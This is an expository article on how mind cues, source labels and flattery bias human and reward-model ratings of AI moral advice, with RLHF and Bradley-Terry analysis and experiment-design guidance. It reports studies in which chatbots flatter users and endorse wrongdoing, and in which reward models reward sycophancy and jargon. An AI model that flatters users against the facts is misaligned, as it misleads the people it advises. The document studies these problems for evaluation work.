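The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better" than that of an average human. Blind ratings support a narrower claim, that readers who didn't know who had written the answers often preferred the models' answers to the human answers they were compared with. These ratings are useful evidence about moral performance because authorship labels can't have influenced them.

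Readers' ratings are imperfect evidence even about performance, since readers can be wrong about which answer is morally appropriate. Most of the judgments in Aharoni's experiment were easy, such as that armed robbery is wrong, so the raters were largely comparing explanations of a verdict they already accepted. On a harder question, raters might prefer a persuasive answer that gives bad advice. Aharoni and colleagues worry about this, and compare such answers to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth.

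Moral competence also depends on why the system gives its answer. A written explanation may not reveal this, because a model may have learned to write the kind of explanation people approve of without relying on those reasons to reach its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* examined more than 600 answers to moral dilemmas from 13 language models, classifying them by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's proposed stages of human moral development. It reports sophisticated rhetoric together with systematic logical incoherence. However, AI models did the classifying, and a system could be morally competent without developing as a child does. The incoherence is the more worrying finding, because a reader who sees only one answer cannot notice it.

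Blind ratings of a single answer can't show whether a model would change its judgment when the relevant facts change. Suppose two models are asked about wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and both write equally thoughtful paragraphs about respect for the mourners. Blind raters would give them the same high score. If the models are then told that the dead man had asked everyone to come in the T-shirt of his favourite football team, one might answer that wearing it shows respect, while the other repeats its paragraph about formal clothes.

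## Preference data and reward models

Researchers call the standard way of training a chatbot on preference data reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four main steps:

1. A chatbot writes two responses to the same prompt, such as a question about whether to report a colleague for theft.
2. A rater reads both and chooses one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, or reward.
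4. The developer trains the chatbot to write responses with higher rewards, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model is trained on raters' choices without their reasons. One rater may choose a response because its advice takes the colleague's family into account, and another because it sounds concerned. Both choices are recorded the same way, so the reward model can learn to give high rewards to responses that sound concerned, even if the developer only wanted good advice.

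### Adding mind cues to the Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, developers commonly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose A 88% of the time.

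Ideally, the reward would equal the response's ethical quality, *Q*. To allow for mind cues, we can add a term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big[(Q_A - Q_B) + b\,(C_A - C_B)\big]$$

*C* is the amount of mind cues in a response, and *b* is the weight raters give each unit. Mind cues make a response more likely to win if *b* is positive and less likely if *b* is negative.

When AI wrote both responses, a general bias against AI cancels out of this equation, just as a rater's leniency does, but only if the rater marks down good and bad responses by the same amount. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, source labels changed the ratings of bad reasoning but not of sound reasoning, so some of the bias might remain in practice.

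When raters compare two responses, the effects of tone, claimed feelings and apparent care don't cancel out if the responses differ in them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other doesn't.

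In this invented example, A is ethically worse than B by 0.4 but has one more unit of mind cues, perhaps a sentence saying the chatbot is sad to hear about the user's trouble.

| Weight on mind cues | Calculation | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | logistic(−0.4) | 40% |
| *b* = 0.8 | logistic(−0.4 + 0.8) | 60% |
| *b* = −0.8 | logistic(−0.4 − 0.8) | 23% |

With *b* = 0.8, most raters choose the worse advice. A negative *b* pushes raters towards the better response here, but if the sad sentence were in B instead, raters with *b* = −0.8 would choose A, which has the worse advice, 60% of the time.

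Raters may also disagree about mind cues. If half of them have *b* = 0.8 and the other half *b* = −0.8, they choose A about 41.5% of the time overall. That is almost the same as for unbiased raters, although every rater here is strongly biased. An average *b* near zero therefore doesn't prove that mind cues have no effect.

*b* also includes effects other than perceived-mind bias. Raters can vote against a sentence of sympathy because it wastes the reader's time, or for it because comfort is part of good advice to someone who is grieving. Separating these effects from the bias takes an experiment and a suitable analysis.

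### How training can enlarge a small preference

A 60% preference in the data can produce a chatbot that gives the worse advice far more than 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the last training step, in which the odds of the chatbot giving A rather than B change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{k(r_A - r_B)}$$

Here *k* is how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot originally gave each response from the example half the time. With *b* = 0.8, the reward model would learn to score A 0.4 higher than the other response, instead of 0.4 lower as it would without the bias.

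| Strength of training | Chatbot gives A, biased raters | Chatbot gives A, unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| *k* = 5 | 88% | 12% |
| *k* = 10 | 98% | 2% |

Stronger training makes the chatbot more consistently give the kind of response the reward model ranks higher, even when that ranking is wrong. The bias matters most when two responses are close enough in quality for mind cues to reverse their ranking. It also matters only if the chatbot sometimes writes both kinds of response, with and without those cues. If the original chatbot almost never claims to have feelings, for example, training has very little to amplify.

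Counting wins can also mislead an evaluator about what the reward model will learn. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, the average difference in reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, not the average share of wins. Suppose ten pairs each contain one response that expresses feelings. In nine pairs, 60% of raters choose that response. In the tenth, the chatbot tells a widow that it knows how she feels because its own wife died, and only 1% choose it. The emotional responses win 54% of the choices overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.1 because the one very unpopular response outweighs the nine slightly popular ones. The reward model would therefore score the emotional responses slightly lower on average.

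Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a chatbot wrote 64 responses that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The responses that accepted the mistake got a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

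The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory, although the questions were about facts, not ethics, and the same reward models favoured the correction on most of them.

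### Do raters favour mind cues?

The largest body of evidence suggests that *b* is slightly negative. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human-like a text's tone is by using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether the text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". A greeting such as "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. Across more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, the preferred responses had a less human-like tone on average.

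The gap was largest in PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about values and controversial issues, where preferred responses were 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception. There, preferred responses were 3% more human-like, probably because a friendly reply such as "Hi! How can I help you?" suits a greeting. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, preferred responses were less human-like on every topic.

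These are correlations, though, and the human-like responses often had other faults. In one pair, where someone asked how to make some code run asynchronously, the losing response began with an offer to help, while the winning one began with an explanation. In another, a chatbot that claimed to be 30 years old lost to one that said it was an AI. Raters may have preferred useful and accurate answers without caring about tone. An AI model supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, so that part of the evidence isn't about human raters.

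Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also trained a chatbot to sound less human and asked people to compare its responses with the original's. Raters preferred the less human-like response for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their comments suggest they wanted different things. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", but one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry, "since they do not feel things".

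That last comment is one of the clearest signs that a rater's view of a system's mind influenced a choice. Whether it shows bias depends on what the rater was asked, because a false claim to have feelings makes a response less honest but doesn't make its advice worse.

#### Positive and flattering responses

Other evidence suggests a positive *b*. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that preferred responses in PRISM and UltraFeedback used more emotionally positive language than rejected ones. The gap was again larger in PRISM, where preferred responses were both more positive and less human-like. People may like cheerful responses without wanting them to sound human.

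This is also only a correlation. The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up the emotional words in a text, so a long, mildly positive answer can score higher than a short one. Raters may have chosen the longer answer because it was more complete.

Experiments on flattery provide stronger evidence because they assign responses at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested eleven AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all the selected posts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

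In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, people imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. Those who received endorsement also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

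If the forum's verdicts were correct, people rated the ethically worse advice higher. Participants often described the chatbots that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair", so asking people to reward objectivity might not solve the problem. However, each participant rated only one reply or conversation, and might have noticed the flattery if they had seen a critical reply beside it.

A response can flatter a user, for example with "You were right", without seeming to feel anything, so flattery is distinct from a mind cue. One of these experiments separated the two by giving 804 people either an endorsing or a critical reply, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, but style had no significant overall effect on quality ratings, trust or willingness to use the chatbot again. The warm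 style reduced the extra moral trust people placed in endorsing replies, but this result was barely significant.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing *b* directly, and it suggests that a human-like style matters less than agreement. It doesn't establish that *b* is zero. The 95% interval for the effect of endorsement on quality extends about a third of a point in either direction, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a smaller effect of style. The average could also hide differences between people who like a warm style and people who find it false.

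In another experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told people that the same reply came from either a human or an AI. The human label raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, as much as endorsement had in the experiment on style. In preference data where AI wrote both responses, most of the label's effect would cancel, but the effect of endorsement would remain. A bias that is large in a study comparing humans with AI can therefore have little effect on a reward model.

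#### From mind cues to ethical preferences

The wording of a response can change how human a chatbot seems. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of two versions of the same chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers instructed one version to show many human-like behaviours, such as empathy and claims to have feelings, and the other to show few. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25.

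But participants in that experiment didn't choose between pieces of ethical advice, and the studies of preferences didn't measure how much agency or experience raters saw in each response. The claim that perceived mind changes ethical preference labels is therefore an inference from evidence that mind cues change how people see a chatbot, that perceived mind can change moral judgments, and that raters reward some features for reasons other than ethical quality.

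The two kinds of cue are also hard to separate in ordinary chatbot responses. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 14 human-like behaviours in four chatbots. Only two, validating the user and saying "I" or "me", appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Validation can make a chatbot seem caring and can also tell users they are right, so a rater's choice of a validating response doesn't alone show which of these the rater liked. Human-like behaviour was also most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where people are likely to ask for moral advice.

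A single value of *b* is probably too simple. The evidence suggests a positive weight for agreeing with the user, a weight near zero for general warmth and perhaps a negative one for claiming feelings that people think an AI can't have. Randomised experiments support the positive weight, but the evidence for the negative one is mostly a few raters' comments. A study that combined all three behaviours into one "human-likeness" score could find no effect because the positive and negative effects cancelled out.

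### When reward models and raters differ

A reward model can also pick up a bias that its raters barely have or lack entirely. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that might distort rewards: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had an AI model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were AI rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

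On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with the reward models' choices (0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the raters' majority choice on more than half the pairs.

The data used to train these reward models offer a possible explanation. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That is a weak preference, and jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so a reward model may learn to reward jargon itself, even where people don't want it. The same could happen with mind cues if, for example, the more thoughtful responses in a dataset also tended to sound more caring.

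For sycophancy, though, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did. General-purpose AI models asked to choose between the responses favoured it more, about 75–85% of the time compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with AI to avoid human bias could therefore end up with more sycophancy.

People preferred flattery in the *Science* experiments but not in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, perhaps because the *Science* participants were judging replies about their own behaviour, real or imagined. Raters in the other study judged replies to someone else's opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Shapira and colleagues similarly suggest, but have not tested, that training data will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the response. Having someone else choose might reduce this bias, though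 it wouldn't stop raters from responding to apparent feelings.

Correcting a reward model without knowing the direction of its bias can make the bias worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples that penalised the exaggerated features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, so the extra penalty pushed them further away. A developer who penalised every mind cue could make the same mistake.

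#### Reward models on moral stories

Reward models can often distinguish right from wrong in simple cases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested them on *Moral Stories*, a collection of story pairs in which a person follows a social norm in one version and breaks it in the other. With the norm left unstated, five leading models gave the higher reward to the norm-following version in 88–95% of pairs.

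The same models scored only 70–75% on *ETHICS*, a test based on several moral theories. Part of the gap came from how the researchers posed the questions. On one set of everyday moral judgments, a model's accuracy rose from 39% to over 99% when the prompt explained what to look for. A low score on such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how well the reward model understands ethics.

However, a high score doesn't rule out a bias towards mind cues, because the researchers didn't vary such cues and the pairs in *Moral Stories* are clear-cut. Suppose the norm-following version is better by 3 units but the other has one more unit of mind cues. The Bradley-Terry model gives the better version a 95% chance of winning if *b* = 0, and still a 90% chance if *b* = 0.8. The same bias reversed the majority in the earlier example, where the difference in quality was only 0.4. A test for this bias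 needs pairs that are close in ethical quality and differ in mind cues.

Some tests may give reward models credit for relying on the wrong feature. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the pronoun "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A reward model could do well on those questions by giving low scores to anything in the first person. It might then also give low scores to good moral advice that began "I think you should tell her."

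### Raters who contradict themselves

The equations so far are based on the assumption that each rater has a stable preference for the reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no such preference, particularly on questions about values. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

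Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, and gave the same request, worded differently, a 0.

If these contradictions were purely random, they would only weaken the signal. Suppose a fifth of the choices in the invented example were coin tosses. Unbiased raters would choose A 42% of the time instead of 40%, and raters with *b* = 0.8 would choose it 58% of the time instead of 60%. Each group's majority choice would stay the same.

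However, the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other raters did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

That doesn't prove the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so strict raters may look consistent partly because of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore make the results stricter without making them more accurate. The raters also scored prompts rather than choosing between responses, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

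Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that many people form their opinions as they answer, based on whatever stands out at the time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. An AI's claim to have feelings would also stand out, so raters with no firm view of a dilemma might rely on it more. This is a guess, but an evaluator could test it by showing some pairs twice, with the mind cues moved from one response to the other.

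Consistency checks can't remove a bias that raters apply consistently. Someone who always chooses the response that sounds more caring would pass every such check. Adding more raters won't help either if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, without yet having data, that working under prolonged stress may change which responses raters reward. Individual differences in mood would tend to average out across a large group, but a change that affected most of the group in the same direction would become part of the reward.

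## Designing a study that isolates the bias

If most raters share a bias, they will agree with each other, and the finished ratings will look normal. To find the bias, the evaluator needs an experiment that keeps the behaviour the same, changes what raters believe about whoever produced it, and checks whether the ratings change. Designing the study involves seven decisions, which are easier to make in order because the early ones limit the later ones.

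Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his friend has twice driven home drunk, and asks whether to report him. An evaluator has raters score the chatbot's advice and wants to know how much their scores depend on the mind they perceive in the chatbot.

### Fix the behaviour to be rated

The evaluator first writes down everything that has to stay the same in every version. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, did this for eight money problems. For each problem they drew up a skeleton with the facts, the governing principle, the trade-off, the recommendation and its limits, and then wrote every version of the advice around it. A skeleton for the drunk driver could have four points:

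- The friend is endangering other people.
- The user should talk to him while he is sober.
- The user should report him if he does it again.
- The user should call the police at once if he is about to drive.

The study also needs some bad advice, because labels may hardly change ratings of good answers. Nahar and colleagues showed some participants a sound comment on each news article and others a fallacious one, so the topic couldn't explain any difference between the two. In the drunk driver case, the evaluator could write a second skeleton that advises doing nothing because nobody got hurt.

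### Build matched versions

To measure only the effect of a source label, an evaluator can keep each text the same and change the label. But a label changes several of a rater's beliefs at once, including beliefs about the author's expertise and effort. To isolate the effect of perceived mind more closely, the evaluator can tell every rater that an AI wrote the advice and vary the mind cues in the advice.

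Some cues are better candidates than others. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that people who knew a text came from an AI saw more consciousness in it when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and less when it displayed knowledge. The evidence is thin, though. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that the sample was small and Korean, and describes the results as correlational.

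Varying one cue at a time helps isolate the bias. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) separately varied whether a chatbot had a human name and picture, expressed emotion, and used emojis. The picture showed only the back of a head, so that a face, gender or ethnicity wouldn't affect people's answers.

The emotional chatbot in that experiment would confound a study of ethics. After an error, it expressed sadness and blamed itself, while the other chatbot only described the causes. Accepting blame is itself morally relevant, so raters could prefer the emotional chatbot for doing so, whether or not they thought it had feelings.

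The same thing can happen in a single sentence. "I'm frightened for the people he might hit" expresses a feeling, but it also gives a reason to act. If the plain version doesn't mention those people, it is worse advice. The evaluator should put the reason in both versions and the feeling in only one:

| Plain version | Version with a mind cue |
|---|---|
| "He could kill someone. Talk to him while he is sober." | "He could kill someone, and it upsets me to think about it. Talk to him while he is sober." |

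#### Checking that a rewrite kept the moral content

Kapadia and colleagues checked by hand that their versions contained the same information and were similar in length. A stricter check is to have two readers who don't know the study's purpose list the recommendation, reasons and exceptions in each version. If the lists differ, the evaluator rewrites the pair. A separate group should also rate the perceived agency and experience of each version, because a cue that changes neither rating can't test for perceived-mind bias.

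Counting words and sentences is also useful, but an average can hide large differences within pairs. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) compared 30 literary passages by a human writer with GPT-4's versions of them. GPT-4's versions were only about nine words longer on average, a difference that could easily be chance, but in one pair the human passage had 432 words and GPT-4's had 135. This mattered little in that study because it showed the same pairs under different labels. In a study that compares two versions of an answer, such a gap could account for the whole result, so the versions in each pair have to match in length.

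If an AI model does the rewriting, it will probably change more than the evaluator asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had told it to change. Their solution was to have the model rewrite each text twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Expresses feelings | Has typos | Average rating |
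|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 5.1 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 5.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that feelings add 0.1 points. But both rewrites lack typos, so the fairer comparison is between them:

effect of the cue = rating with the cue added − rating with the cue added and then removed

This gives 5.1 − 5.3 = −0.2, so the feelings lowered the rating. The original and the second rewrite should score about the same, but they differ by 0.3, so the rewriting probably changed something else.

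Reber and colleagues designed this method for reward models, and it depends on two assumptions that may not hold in a study of human raters. The first is that the rewriter makes the same stray changes whether it adds or removes the cue, but a model that removes feelings may also remove some consideration for the friend. The second is that stray changes have the same effect with or without the cue, but to a person, a typo might make an expression of sadness seem more sincere. Researchers who use double rewriting therefore still need to check the moral content.

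### Assign labels at random

A full labelling experiment randomly assigns raters to three groups, or arms. Raters see no source labels in the blind arm, correct labels in the true-label arm, and false labels in the swapped-label arm.

Haverals and Martin used all three. Their study is about literary style, but the same design would work for moral advice. The human passages came from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau uses many styles to tell the same short story about a quarrel on a bus. Each of 556 participants read five pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or science fiction.

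| Arm | What participants saw | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | "A" and "B" | 55.3% |
| True labels | The correct author of each passage | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | The two authors reversed | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in every arm, so the labels must explain the gap of 13.7 percentage points between the true-label and swapped-label arms. Choices in the true-label arm reflect both a preference for the text and a preference for its labeled author. Swapping the labels reverses only the preference for the author, so the midpoint of the two arms estimates how people would choose if the labels had no effect. The midpoint is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% in the blind arm.

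Each participant saw only one kind of labelling, because people who see several may work out what the study is about. The blind arm didn't mention AI, and the researchers even left out a question about participants' own use of AI tools.

The labels were less well matched. One named Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator, while the other named GPT-4, so some of the 13.7 points could reflect respect for Queneau. The researchers found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but the repeat used only AI models as judges. For moral advice, "written by a person" and "written by an AI system" would be a fairer pair.

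#### Why the true-label arm is necessary

Kapadia and colleagues also used three arms, with 285 US adults. The advice was about money, so this study didn't test ethics either. They wrote the advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum, keeping the same structure each time. There are exactly two ways to mislabel all three sources at once, and they used both.

AI-style advice was rated nearly as highly with its correct label as with a false one. Compared with the blind arm, swapped labels raised its ratings for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation by 0.42 standard deviations each. Correct labels raised them by 0.31 and 0.40, though the 0.31 increase wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps any label helps, or perhaps the blind group happened to be stricter. Without the correct-label arm, the results would have looked like a penalty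 for AI that disappears when a false label hides the source.

#### Separating the text from the label

The true-label and swapped-label arms together contain every combination of text and label. Suppose raters score moral advice from 1 to 7 and give these averages, which are invented:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Human text | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
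| Average | 4.35 | 5.05 | |

In the full table, the AI text averages 4.9 over both labels and the human text 4.5, so raters preferred the AI's advice, with a text effect of +0.4. The label effect is −0.7, because ratings average 4.35 under the AI label and 5.05 under the human label. Since the label effect is larger than the text effect, researchers who used only true labels would compare 4.6 for the AI with 4.9 for the human and wrongly conclude that the AI's advice is 0.3 points worse.

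If *T* is the text effect and *L* is the label effect, the AI's lead in each arm is

$$D_{\text{true}} = T + L, \qquad D_{\text{swapped}} = T - L$$

and therefore

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{true}} + D_{\text{swapped}}}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

Here the AI's lead is −0.3 with true labels and 5.2 − 4.1 = 1.1 with swapped labels. Half the sum is 0.4, and half the difference is −0.7.

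Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran a real version of this design. Participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by people or by GPT-4, and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with it:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 3.91 | 4.13 |
| Human advice | 3.52 | 3.64 |

The text effect is +0.44 and the label effect is −0.17, so the AI's advice is still rated higher with true labels (3.91 against 3.64). The label effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

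The researchers also asked whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations. An AI label lowered the average rating by only 0.13, although one would expect it to matter most for this question. Participants may have judged how the advice sounded rather than what they believed about its author. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an AI label changes how much feeling raters perceive.

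#### How many systems each rater sees

Testing several AI systems on the same raters saves money, but one system's bad behaviour can lower people's opinion of the others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) told 684 people about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, Ezal followed normal procedure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally.

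| Whom participants rated | After Ezal behaved normally | After Ezal behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, when Ezal was an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when Ezal was human | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One AI's bad act made AIs in general look worse by 1.1 points, while a human's bad act hardly affected how humans in general were seen. An earlier experiment asked about narrower groups. There, a chatbot assistant's bad act made other chatbot assistants look worse, and a human assistant's bad act did the same for other human assistants. So the difference between AIs and humans doesn't always appear. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

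They measured opinions of a whole category immediately after the story, so the effect on ratings of the next chatbot's advice could be smaller. It could still distort a comparison. Suppose chatbot A's advice deserves a 3 and chatbot B's deserves a 5, but B loses 0.6 points whenever a rater has just seen A, while A's score is the same in either order.

| Order | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
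| A always first | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Random order | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Each rater sees only one chatbot | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Randomising the order in which raters see systems A and B halves the distortion but doesn't remove it, because seeing A first lowers B's score, while seeing B first doesn't change A's. When raters give absolute scores, the safest design therefore shows each rater only one system under one label. If the budget doesn't allow this, the evaluator should randomise the order and check whether the result holds when the analysis includes only the first system each rater saw.

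Having each rater judge both AI and human authors can bias the comparison. Suppose raters mark down other AIs after one AI gives a bad answer, but don't do the same with humans. A rater who sees five of each would then rate the humans higher on average, even if both groups made the same number of mistakes.

### Choose a human comparison group

Anyone who wants to claim that an AI gives better moral advice than people has to compare its answers with human ones, and decide which people should supply them. A developer who is only choosing between two chatbots can leave human answers out.

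The experiment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* is a good model for collecting such answers. The researchers recruited 51 people to write advice and gave GPT-4 comparable instructions. They screened all the texts and picked five at random. Random selection makes the texts representative of what the recruits and GPT-4 usually write, though five is a small sample.

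The human advisers could also earn a £2 bonus if a reader followed their advice. Paying people gives them a reason to try, but this bonus rewards persuasion. A study of ethics would do better to pay for advice that judges blind to its source consider sound.

Picking the best or most convincing texts changes what the comparison measures. Festor and colleagues used advice that other people had already rated for how human it seemed, and took the 50 most human-seeming texts from each source. GPT-4 had written its texts under instructions to sound human. The text effect of +0.44 therefore applies to AI advice written and selected to seem human, and ordinary chatbot advice might do better or worse.

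The label should also accurately describe the people who wrote the answers. "A professional ethicist" and "a member of the public" are both human labels, but the first also signals expertise. If a chatbot's users would otherwise ask a friend, the fairest comparison is with advice from ordinary people, labeled as such.

### Choose a vignette or live interaction

A vignette is a short written story or exchange that raters read and judge. The main argument for vignettes is that they let researchers control exactly what a message contains and how it is labelled. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which compares messages with and without an AI label, makes this argument. The main objection is that people may judge real encounters differently, as the smaller gaps between humans and machines in live studies suggest.

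*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a live study can vary only the label. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was an AI and not human, and others saw no banner. The banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Most people who didn't see it probably assumed they were talking to an AI anyway, and a label can't change people's ratings if they already believe what it says.

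Other participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted its morals somewhat less, but were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right. How people rate a chatbot can change without changing how much it influences them, so an evaluator who cares about influence has to measure it separately.

Live conversations are also harder to interpret because the label can affect what the user writes. Someone who believes they are talking to a person may reveal more and get better advice. The difference in ratings would then partly reflect a real difference in quality. One compromise is to let people discuss the problem freely and then show everyone the same prewritten advice. Researchers can't do this with people's own conflicts, but they could give every participant the story of the drunk driver.

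### Check what raters believed

Raters form beliefs about a text's source even when nobody tells them what it is. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to evaluate research abstracts written by humans, written by an AI or edited by an AI. They told some participants the source and had the others guess. Those who guessed couldn't reliably tell the sources apart, but they were confident in their guesses, and their ratings varied with what they believed the source was.

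The evaluator should therefore ask about beliefs in every arm, including the blind one. The questions have to come after the last rating, because they would otherwise make raters think about AI while rating. Three are enough:

1. "What did we tell you about who wrote this advice?"
2. "Who do you think really wrote it, and how sure are you?"
3. "How capable is the author of making plans? Of feeling pain?"

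The first question tests whether raters remember the label, and the second tests whether they believe it, because a rater can remember a label without believing it. The third checks whether the label or cue changed how much agency or experience raters perceived.

Many raters will fail the memory question, and removing them can create the kind of differences between arms that random assignment is meant to prevent. Festor and colleagues removed 288 of their 931 participants for failing the question, which left 268 people in the AI-label arm, 218 in the human-label arm and only 155 in the arm without a label. If the arms started out about equal, the arm without a label lost half its people, while the AI-label arm lost roughly one in seven. Perhaps people found it harder to remember that they had received no information. The people who remained may have differed between arms in attentiveness.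 In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the arm without a label.

It is better to keep all participants in the main analysis and, as an extra check, report separate results for those who identified the labels correctly. Nahar and colleagues reported both, and the labels still changed ratings of bad reasoning among those who identified them correctly.

### Set the sample size

The number of raters depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. Researchers usually express it as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They also choose the power, the chance that the study will find an effect of that size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

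$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The table allows for a small correction and assumes that ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5:

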